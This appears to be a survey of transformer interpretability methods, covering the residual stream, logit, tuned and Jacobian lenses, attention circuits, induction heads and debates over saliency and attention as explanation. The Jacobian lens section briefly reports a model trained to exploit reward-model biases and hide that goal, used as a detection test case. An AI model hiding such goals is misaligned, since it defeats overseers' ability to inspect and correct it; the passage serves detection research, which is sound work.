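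Virtual weights also leave out all effects along indirect paths. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note published on a Columbia University website, objects to the common description of the stream as "linear" for this reason. If a researcher adds a vector to the stream at layer 10, the vector is still in the sum at layer 40. But all the layers in between have received a different input and respond to it non-linearly, so the total effect may be very different from the direct one. The formula for virtual weights still holds, but the stream's additive structure doesn't guarantee that an edit will have a predictable effect, so researchers need experiments to find out whether a particular edit works.

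### Bandwidth and deletion

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the 25 layers before that point together have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the 25 after it. With a stream of 1,000 dimensions, 100,000 neurons would have to send their results to another 100,000 through 1,000 numbers. Elhage and colleagues treat the dimensions as a limited "bandwidth" and conclude that the layers must communicate in superposition.

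Layers can avoid some interference by using different subspaces. A single attention head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, and the embedding and unembedding tables mostly use a fairly small fraction of the stream, which leaves the rest for the layers. But information stays in the stream until something removes it. A neuron could remove a feature by reading along the feature's direction d and writing along −d. If the stream contains 3d, the neuron's activation is 3 and it adds −3d, which cancels the feature.

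Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such "memory management". Some MLP neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, and some attention heads mostly attend to the current token and seem to subtract what they read. But these components might delete information only under certain conditions, as part of some other calculation.

Old information can also fade without being deleted. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that the stream's length grows by about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, making it about eight times longer over 48 layers. Each layer rescales the stream before reading it, so a feature that stayed the same size throughout would end up with about an eighth of its original relative strength. The post's favoured explanation is that drowning out an old feature is easier than cancelling it precisely.

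Elhage and colleagues expected such a crowded bottleneck to be unusually hard to interpret, which was a major reason they were interested in virtual weights. Yet much of the later work examines the stream directly, and one simple method for doing so was already more than a year old when their paper appeared.

### The logit lens

In 2020, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist applied the unembedding table, W_U, to the stream after earlier layers, which gives next-token scores, or logits, before the model has finished:

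lens(xₗ) = softmax(W_U · norm(xₗ)),

where norm is the model's final normalization. This amounts to treating the outputs of all the remaining layers as zero. In *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), the method produces sensible guesses from about the middle of GPT-2 onwards. In a passage from the GPT-3 paper's abstract, the model had to continue "an aut". At first the top guess was "oreceptor", and only later "oregressive". After "model with 175", the top guess was "million" before it changed to a comma, though the correct continuation was "billion".

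Researchers had already trained classifiers to make predictions from the intermediate layers of image networks, but each layer needed its own output weights, whereas the logit lens needs no training. nostalgebraist suggested that the lens works because layers add to the stream, which creates little pressure to change its axes, and because the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones.

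He also said that the lens shows only part of what the stream contains. In a sentence that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top guess only in the very last layers. The model must have kept the information in some other form until then.

### Errors of the logit lens

On other models the method often fails. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that for BLOOM and a small OPT model, the method's top guess in more than half the layers was often the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the method systematically gave some words too much probability and others too little. Its predictions, averaged over many texts, differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the outputs of a small and a large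 Pythia model.

There are two likely reasons. Later layers may add much the same vector to the stream every time, and the logit lens leaves it out. The directions that represent features can also drift from layer to layer, so the unembedding table misreads the earlier ones. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix Aₗ and a vector bₗ for each layer:

tuned lens(xₗ) = logit lens(Aₗxₗ + bₗ).

Training adjusts these corrections to bring each layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Belrose and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 20 billion parameters and found its predictions more accurate and much less biased. A correction trained for one layer usually also worked on nearby layers, which suggests the drift is gradual.

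The tuned lens may predict a model's output more accurately than the logit lens but describe the calculation less well. Suppose a model is asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, and it identifies "spider" before reaching "eight". Training pushes the tuned lens to show "eight" as early as possible, using anything in the residual stream that correlates with that answer. A researcher interested in the intermediate step might therefore learn more from the cruder logit lens.

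Neither lens shows which information the model uses. As *PatchLens* (2026) points out, later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and information the model relies on may never rank highly. The logit lens is still useful for finding intermediate results. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) applied it to models given meaningless filler tokens before answering an arithmetic problem, and found the intermediate numbers in the stream at the filler positions. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) treats such readings as evidence of what the stream represents, and adds interventions to test whether the model uses that information.

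### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published a lens based on causal effects. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start by asking how a tiny change to the stream at layer l would change the final stream, at the same position and at later ones. The answer is a table of gradients, the Jacobian. They average it over positions and a thousand prompts:

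Jₗ = average of ∂x_final / ∂xₗ.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then applies the model's usual output step to Jₗxₗ. It lists the words that the current activations would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, in an average context. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. If Jₗ were the identity matrix, the result would be the logit lens.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about an old painting while computing 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation. At a token in the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers the rest of the word being copied. Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in its reward system and hide this goal. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words even on unrelated questions,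 whereas the logit lens showed neither. Overall, though, they found that the logit lens captured much of the same structure, but less reliably in earlier layers.

They also tested whether the directions affect what the model reports. When Claude was about to name "soccer" as the sport it had thought of, swapping the J-lens directions for "soccer" and "rugby" made it answer "rugby". They then split the model's representations of concepts into a part made of a few J-lens directions, which typically held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the first part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. Some effect was expected because the directions were chosen for their effect on the output, but the size of the difference suggests that a small part of the stream matters disproportionately for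 what the model can report.

Gurnee and colleagues compare this part to the "global workspace" that one theory of consciousness attributes to the brain, but take no position on whether the model has experiences. The lens does not depend on that comparison. Others, including *MicroLens* (2026) and Hugging Face in *J-Space*, have begun to try the lens on open models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses it to compare language models with vision models.

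Each J-lens direction stands for a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the lists are mostly noise. The model can also carry out routine calculations without the directions that the J-lens finds, so a harmful habit might not show up. Other recent methods train a model to describe activations in whole sentences, which can express relationships that a list of words cannot. However, these methods take more compute and can produce plausible descriptions of things that are not in the activations.

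## Attention heads and induction heads

Only attention heads move information between token positions, so any circuit that connects two tokens must include at least one head. Elhage and colleagues had to work out how to interpret a head's weights before they could look for such circuits.

### The QK and OV circuits

An attention head has four tables of weights, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. At every position, it multiplies the stream x by the first three, which gives a query, a key and a value. The score that determines how much position i attends to position j is the product of the query at i and the key at j:

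sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ.

Softmax turns the scores for position i into shares of attention that add up to 1. For all positions at once, this is

A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x).

The head then adds up the values in these proportions, multiplies the sum by W_O and adds the result to the stream at position i:

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ.

In the text where the model has to continue "Jane" with "Austen", for example, the earlier "Austen" might have a score of 3 and four other tokens a score of 0 each. "Austen" would then receive e³/(e³ + 4), or about 83%, of the attention, so most of what the head adds at "Jane" would come from "Austen".

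The four tables appear in these formulas only as two products. W_Qᵀ W_K, the QK circuit, determines where a head attends, and W_O W_V, the OV circuit, determines what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues justify studying them separately with a thought experiment in which a model with only attention layers runs twice, the second time with all attention shares fixed at their values from the first run. In the second run, the next-token scores are a linear function of the tokens, apart from the rescaling of the stream.

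Heads in the same layer also work independently of each other. The usual description joins their results into one long list and multiplies it by one large table, because computers do this faster. But cutting the table into blocks gives the same answer. For two heads with results r₁ and r₂,

[W₁ W₂] · (r₁, r₂) = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂,

so each head simply adds its own output to the stream.

Written this way, attention is a generalization of convolution. A head that always attended one position to the left would act like a filter's weights at that offset, and 25 heads, each attending to a different offset, could replace a five-by-five filter. Other heads attend based on content, for instance to the previous verb, however far back it is. Elhage and colleagues hoped this similarity would help organize a transformer's weights, as the grids of weights between curve detectors had done for InceptionV1.

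### Paths through models with zero, one and two layers

Since every layer adds to the residual stream, a researcher can multiply out the whole model into a sum with one term for each path from an input token to the output. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. They write it with tensor products, but *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* shows that it also works with ordinary matrices.

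Let tᵢ stand for the token at position i, W_E for the embedding table and W_U for the unembedding table. A model with no layers has a single path and gives the scores W_U W_E tᵢ, which depend only on the current token. One attention layer adds a path through each head:

W_U W_E tᵢ + Σ_h Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (W_U W_Oʰ W_Vʰ W_E) tⱼ.

The expression in brackets is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. It shows how much attending to one token raises the score of another. A second table of the same size, W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, shows how strongly each token attends to each other token.

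Together the two tables describe skip-trigrams, patterns of three tokens in which an earlier token and the current one make some next token more likely. For example, when "in" follows an earlier "keep", a head makes "mind" more likely. Some of these patterns are hard to understand without outside knowledge. "Israel" followed later by "K" makes "nes" more likely because Israel's parliament is the Knesset.

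The weights also explain some mistakes. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Its QK circuit links "keep" to "in" and "at", and its OV circuit links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but neither circuit involves all three words. Researchers can predict this small fault from the weights without running the model.

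Most heads in the one-layer model copied tokens. Elhage and colleagues measured this using the eigenvalues of each head's OV table M, the numbers λ for which some mixture of tokens v satisfies Mv = λv. If λ is positive, the tokens in the mixture raise their own scores. A random table has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, whereas the tables for 10 of the model's 12 heads had mostly positive ones. The test is not conclusive, because a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own scores.

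With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has some 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression. Each step in the calculation is understandable, but nobody could keep all of it in mind.

A second attention layer makes a larger difference, because its heads read a stream to which the first layer has already added. An earlier head can affect a later one in three ways:

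- In Q-composition, the earlier head's output contributes to the later head's query.
- In K-composition, it contributes to the later head's key.
- In V-composition, it contributes to the later head's value.

Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. V-composition changes only what the later head copies, so the two heads act like one additional "virtual" head. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token would together move information two positions. A model with two layers of 12 heads has 144 virtual heads, but when the researchers removed all the paths through two heads from their model, its loss hardly changed.

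The important composition in that model was K-composition between several second-layer heads and one first-layer head that attends mainly to the previous token. A bug in the group's software hid some of the other connections in the original diagram. The corrected version shows that two of the second-layer heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### An induction head on "Dursley"

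Elhage and colleagues named these second-layer heads induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. The group often demonstrated this on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, which mentions "Mrs Dursley" near the beginning and "Mr Dursley" a little later. If the model splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley", then at the second "urs" an induction head finds the first "urs" and predicts "ley".

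1. At the first "ley", the previous-token head has attended to "urs" and copied information about it into the stream. That position now represents both its own token, "ley", and the token before it, "urs".
2. At the second "urs", the induction head computes a query for "urs". Its key table reads the part of the stream to which the previous-token head wrote, so the key at the first "ley" represents "urs" too. The query and the key match, and "ley" receives a high share of the attention.
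3. The induction head's value table reads the other part, the token "ley" itself, and the OV circuit raises the score of "ley" as the next token.

One token earlier, the same steps predict "urs" after "D". Without the previous-token head's contribution to the keys, the query would match the first "urs" instead of "ley", and the induction head would copy the wrong token. Language researchers were already debating the use of attention shares to explain a model's output, and this example illustrates a problem with it. The induction head's attention to "ley" shows where the prediction came from, but not how the head found that position.

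Copying what came before can also make predictions worse. Later in the paragraph, "Mrs Potter" appears after two occurrences of "Mrs Dursley", so an induction head wrongly raises the probability of "D" after "Mrs". The family is also called "the Dursleys", and matching only "urs" does not determine whether "ley" or "leys" should follow. A head that matches several preceding tokens is more likely to predict the right one.

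The attention pattern on one famous paragraph could have many explanations, so the researchers also used a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English is no help. The induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token, as the theory predicted. The weights also fit the theory. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues both in the OV circuit, which copies, and in the part of the QK circuit that matches a token with the one preceding another position. The researchers had picked these heads for their large K-composition, which could just as well have come with negative eigenvalues.

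Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested the explanation more directly on its own two-layer models. Adam Scherlis describes the results in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). Replacing the previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous token preserved 99% of the head's effect on the loss. For the induction head, a simple rule based on exact matches of one token preserved about 65%, and including matches of two tokens added another 10%. In one respect, this test was stricter than the one using handwritten curve detectors, because the simplified rule had to work inside the trained model. About a quarter of the induction head's effect remained unexplained, even in a model with two layers and no MLPs.

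### Evidence from larger models

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in language models of any size. They defined in-context learning as predicting later tokens better than earlier ones, which is broader than the common definition of working out a task from a few examples in the prompt. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. They typically found a difference of 0.4 nats, which means the model gives the correct token roughly one and a half times as much probability at the later position.

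They also needed a definition of induction heads that worked in models whose weights they couldn't interpret. They counted a head as an induction head if, on repeated random tokens, it attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raised the attended token's score. This definition includes heads that work by different mechanisms. GPT-2, for example, seems to have induction heads that use Q-composition, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it.

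The study covered 34 models, from one-layer transformers to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads appeared during the same period. The change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the training loss, which is averaged over all kinds of text and would not visibly change with most new abilities. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, had no bump and little in-context learning.

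Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so the researchers changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key before it:

k′ⱼ = αkⱼ + (1 − α)kⱼ₋₁,

where training chooses α between 0 and 1. This "smeared key" does the previous-token head's work, so one layer is enough for an induction head. One-layer models with smeared keys did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

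The most direct evidence came from removing heads one at a time. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased it, apparently because the model then relied on context for some tokens it could normally predict in other ways. In small models with MLP layers, the results were similar but harder to interpret, because removing a head can disrupt neurons that depend on its output.

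Olsson and colleagues had no such ablations for their large models, and they had saved only about 15 snapshots of each model during training. They describe the evidence that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for large ones. Their main alternative explanation is that the bump marks when layers learn to work together. In that case, other kinds of composed heads could form at the same time, and large models have room for many more of them.

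The researchers examined individual heads in the 13-billion-parameter model to show that induction heads could do more than copy. When a text repeated a sentence in English, French and German, one head attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to the next word. Another handled lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65% of this head's attention went to earlier lines of the same type, compared with roughly 25% if it had ignored the type. Both heads also met the definition of an induction head on random tokens, although the translation head had a copying score of only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied text literally. These are chosen examples, so they show that such heads exist but not how much they contribute.

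After the bump, the measure was about the same for a tiny two-layer model as for the largest one, which is hard to reconcile with the common impression that larger models are better at learning from context. *transformer circuits*, an early discussion of the work on the forum LessWrong, called the result extremely surprising and suggested that later changes in training might have gone unnoticed. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which a comparison of the 50th and 500th cannot detect. The measure probably misses much of what people mean by in-context learning, including some of what makes examples in a prompt useful.

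### Later tests of induction heads

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations on models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, far larger than the ones in which Olsson and colleagues had removed heads. The models had to learn to predict artificial token sequences from the context. Removing all induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance performance and made the largest much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. This is good causal evidence, but artificial sequences suit induction heads particularly well, so the result doesn't show how much these heads contribute on ordinary text.

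In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied why induction heads appear so suddenly, using a simplified task and a modified two-layer transformer. They proved that training in this setting stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and found experimentally that only three of these dimensions account for the formation of the induction head. The time the head takes to form grows with the square of the context length. Such a precise account of training is unusual, though it depends on simplifications that make the mathematics possible.

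Models often have several induction heads that seem to do the same thing. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the output of attention layers and found that some of these heads specialize in long matching passages and others in short ones. The simple description of an induction head may therefore cover several more specific roles.

Induction is only one use of composition. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* traces a circuit through heads connected by all three kinds of composition, but the circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance on the task, a modest result for a model with no MLP layers.

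### Attention scores as pairs of features

Elhage and colleagues say the approach from InceptionV1 needed rethinking because of attention heads and the residual stream, and also because attention scores are bilinear, meaning they depend on products of activations at two positions. A weight in a vision circuit connects one feature to another, whereas a weight in a QK circuit matters only when the right feature is present at each position.

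The scores in the toy models depended on pairs of tokens, but in a large model they depend on whatever features the stream contains. If the stream at position i is a sum of directions d_a with activations f_a, and the stream at position j is a sum of directions d_b with activations g_b, the score is

sᵢⱼ = Σ_a Σ_b f_a g_b (d_aᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_b).

With 100 active features at each position, an attention score is the sum of 10,000 terms, so researchers have to hope that a few terms dominate.

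Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used this formula with features from sparse autoencoders to fill a gap in attribution graphs. These graphs show how features influence each other, but they had treated the attention shares as given. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to predict the word after a second "Aunt" in a text that had already mentioned visiting Aunt Sally. The earlier graph showed only that "Sally" came from the first "Sally".

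The new method found the same two steps as in the "Dursley" example, but with more abstract features. At the first "Sally", first-name features interacted with title features at "Aunt", which brought information about the aunt to the name. At the second "Aunt", the important heads attended to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from these heads' keys, the model predicted common aunt names instead of "Sally". For this sentence at least, the result supports Olsson and colleagues' suggestion that more capable induction heads use the same mechanism on more abstract features.

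Even this example was more complicated than it looks. When the aunt was called Mary Sue, two matches between features contributed separately to the same scores. One was between "Mary" and "the token after Mary", and the other was between two "name of aunt or uncle" features. The researchers had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the model's heads to change its answer. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to a token, later ones compensate. Holding the other heads' attention fixed more than halved the number they had to change.

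Researchers also generally expect these heads to have additional roles in other texts. A head may therefore be no better a unit of analysis than a polysemantic neuron, because one head may have several behaviours and one behaviour may be spread over many heads.

The formula also explains only the scores before softmax. A head's attention to one position also depends on the scores at all the others, so a feature can increase attention to one position by lowering the score of another. The method calculates these negative contributions, but researchers still have to find the important ones by hand. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for examining heads over a wide range of text, much as researchers already did with neurons and features.

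## Saliency maps, gradients and attention weights as explanations of text models

Olah wanted to set his work apart from saliency maps, which researchers had already extended from images to text by 2016. Language researchers could also use attention weights, which many of their models contained and which seemed to show how much each word mattered without extra calculation. Saliency maps and attention weights both led to arguments about what an explanation should do, and some of those arguments also apply to the attention heads of transformers.

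### Scoring pixels with gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, where importance is easy to read. If I is the list of pixel values and the score for a class is

S(I) = wᵀI + b,

then the pixels with the largest weights have the most influence. A deep network is not linear, but close to any particular image I₀ it behaves almost as if it were, with the weights

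w = ∂S/∂I, calculated at I₀.

One backward pass through the network computes all of these gradients. A colour pixel has three, and Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value as the pixel's score in the saliency map.

The maps did contain information about where objects were. In a 2013 competition, Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects. Their network was trained only on image labels, and their error rate was 46.4%. The winning system, which was also trained on the objects' locations, had an error rate of 29.9%.

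However, gradients have a basic problem, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

If a model's output rises with an input x until both reach 1, and then stays at 1, the gradient at x = 2 is zero. A saliency map would therefore give x no importance, although x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives each input's exact contribution in a linear model, but here the result is still zero.

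Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids this by passing the output score backwards through the network. In its basic form, LRP divides each neuron's share of the score among that neuron's inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron's sum, they receive three quarters and one quarter of its share.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, instead compares the input x with a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line between the two:

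IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the line passes through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. For any number of inputs, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). In practice, 20 to 300 points along the line are enough to approximate the integral.

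The scores still depend on the choice of attribution method, which the network doesn't determine. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, whose baseline values are (0, 0) and actual values are (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit because it is the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. A rival method from economics, which changes the inputs one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

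"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" justifies its method, integrated gradients, with a set of axioms. One of them is implementation invariance, which requires identical scores for any two networks that give the same output for every input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) violates this axiom because its scores depend on how the network's calculations are arranged. The axiom makes sense for someone who only wants to know which inputs mattered, but it is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know how the network works, since a method that satisfies it cannot distinguish two networks that reach the same outputs through different circuits.

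### From pixels to words

Saphra and Wiegreffe list 2016 papers by Li and colleagues and by Arras and colleagues as early cases of language researchers borrowing saliency methods from vision. Li and colleagues scored words by their gradients and, in separate work, erased parts of a network's representation and recorded how the output changed. Arras and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to text classifiers.

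The formulas carry over, but a researcher has to make two new decisions. One is how to get a single score for each word. The network receives a word as an embedding of perhaps hundreds of numbers, so the gradient for that word is an equally long list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the embedding is (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.5, 1). The length of the gradient is about 1.1, which makes the word look important. Gradient times input, added up over the embedding, is

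0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 0,

which makes it look irrelevant. The length measures how much the output could change if the embedding moved slightly in the most sensitive direction. The product estimates what would happen if the embedding shrank towards zero. Neither measures what would happen if the writer had chosen a different word.

The other decision is which baseline to use. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding of all zeros for text, but this usually doesn't correspond to any word, and neither do the points between it and a real word. Researchers had the same difficulty when they tried to generate text by gradient ascent. For vision models, a black image is at least a valid input, but it isn't perfectly neutral. The formula multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so the black pixels in a photograph of a black cat always score zero. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*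 (2019) describes the choice of baseline as an open research question.

One advantage of text is that a researcher can delete a word, run the model again and measure how the output changes. This "leave-one-out" score needs no gradient or baseline. However, the remaining sentence may be ungrammatical, and the score can miss words that matter together. If a review calls a film both "awful" and "dreadful", and either word is enough for a negative verdict, deleting them one at a time suggests that neither matters.

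### Random weights and reduced sentences

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check for saliency maps. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers and produced the maps again. A map that reflects what a network has learned should look quite different after this change. Plain gradients passed, but guided backpropagation, a variant that gives sharper pictures, produced maps much like the originals. It seems to have mostly traced edges in the photograph, which don't depend on the weights. The check can expose a bad method, but a map can depend on the weights and still be misleading.

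The same year, Feng and colleagues used a procedure called input reduction and found a problem with importance scores for text. They repeatedly removed the word with the lowest score for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. The remaining words should be the ones a person would give as the reason for the prediction, but often they were one or two words that made no sense as a reason, and the model was still confident.

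Either the importance scores were wrong, or they were right and the model made confident predictions from nonsense. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that the models are at least partly at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues had found the same ambiguity with images. If altering the pixels a method ranks as most important lowers the network's score, the method may have found the right pixels, or the network may be reacting to an image unlike its training data. They could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a faulty method from a faulty model or an unnatural input, so they turned to axioms. But axioms can only rule methods out, and a method that satisfies all of them may still explain a particular network poorly.

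### Attention weights and the predictions they leave unchanged

Before transformers, a typical text classifier with attention had two main parts. A recurrent network, often a BiLSTM, read the text in both directions and produced a list of numbers hₜ, the hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer then gave each word a weight αₜ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and passed the weighted sum

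Σₜ αₜhₜ

to the part that made the prediction. Many papers presented the weights as a heat map over the text and treated the darkest words as the reason for the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention weights as explanations on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They first checked whether attention ranks words in the same order as gradients and leave-one-out scores. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews from IMDB, the average τ was 0.37 for gradients and about 0.3 for leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was no higher than 0.14 for either.

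Low agreement does not prove that attention is at fault, and Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as the truth. Many irrelevant words ranked in arbitrary order could also lower τ. But gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention, which such noise alone would not explain. Agreement between attention and gradients also rose to about 0.65 on IMDB when the researchers replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processed each word separately. They suspected the recurrent network, because each of its hidden states can contain information from the whole text. A heat map then highlights one word, although the information may come from others.

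Their other experiments changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. For each text, they shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to "waste", but shuffling typically changed its output by only 0.006. They also searched for "adversarial" weights, which differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that favoured "was" over "waste" and gave the same prediction. The search found very different weights for many texts.

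A small invented example shows how this can happen. If three words contribute 2, 2 and −1 to the score, the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) give

0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7,

and so do the weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The more evenly a recurrent network spreads the relevant information over the hidden states, the less it matters which of them the attention layer picks.

One exception was the task of deciding from hospital discharge notes whether a patient had diabetes. For the positive cases, changing the attention weights changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the notes were strong evidence and nothing else could replace them.

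### Removing the most attended parts

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights identify the important inputs to the attention layer itself, whatever information the encoder had put into them. This is an easier test to pass than identifying the important words. Most of their models were variants of a hierarchical network, which attends to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. They tested only the final attention layer, in models that predicted the topics of Yahoo Answers posts or the ratings of films, products and businesses.

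Serrano and Smith (2019) set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and compared the effect with that of removing a random input in the same way. Removing the input with the highest weight nearly always had the larger effect, which is some evidence that attention weights reflect importance. But the effect was often tiny. In the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of cases, even though the final attention layer usually covered no more than about ten sentences.

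Serrano and Smith then removed inputs one by one, in order of attention, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should require few removals. They compared the attention ranking with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. For every model with an encoder, texts where the gradient ranking required fewer removals outnumbered texts where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Both rankings often required removing a large part of the text, so neither reliably gave a short explanation.

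The encoder made a large difference here too. Predictions changed after fewer removals when each input could contain information only from neighbouring words, and after fewer still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the inputs about as well as gradients did, or better. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that attention's unreliability as an explanation originates before the attention layer. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance and "by no means a fail-safe" one.

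### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept that attention agrees poorly with other measures but object to Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that calculates them and searched for new ones separately for each text. An IMDB review has 179 tokens on average, and a classifier that chooses between positive and negative reduces the 179 weights to a single number. Many different sets of weights can therefore give the same result. The search did not show that any trained model would produce those weights.

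Wiegreffe and Pinter revisited the classification experiments on six datasets, using four tests of their own. They first forced the attention weights to be equal, because there is little point in asking what attention explains if it hardly affects accuracy. The F1 score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes but by less than 0.01 on the two news datasets, which they dropped from the later tests. Some of Jain and Wallace's evidence therefore came from tasks on which attention barely improved the model's performance.

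They next trained each model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from that alone. The weights were surprisingly stable on short sentences from film reviews (SST). They varied a lot on the negative diabetes cases, so finding very different adversarial weights there is less impressive.

For the third test, they gave the original model's attention weights to a much simpler one that looks at each word in isolation. The fourth was a fairer adversary. They trained a whole new model to imitate the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible, by minimizing

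(difference in predictions) − λ · (difference in attention),

summed over the training texts. They then gave this model's weights to the simple one too. The F1 scores of the simple model were:

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
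| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were better than equal ones on every dataset, and the adversarial weights were much worse on three of the four. The attention weights evidently encoded some information about which words are useful. But a word can be useful for the task even if the original model didn't rely on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe the importance that the weights encode as "not model-dependent", so this test provides little evidence about whether attention explains a particular model's decision.

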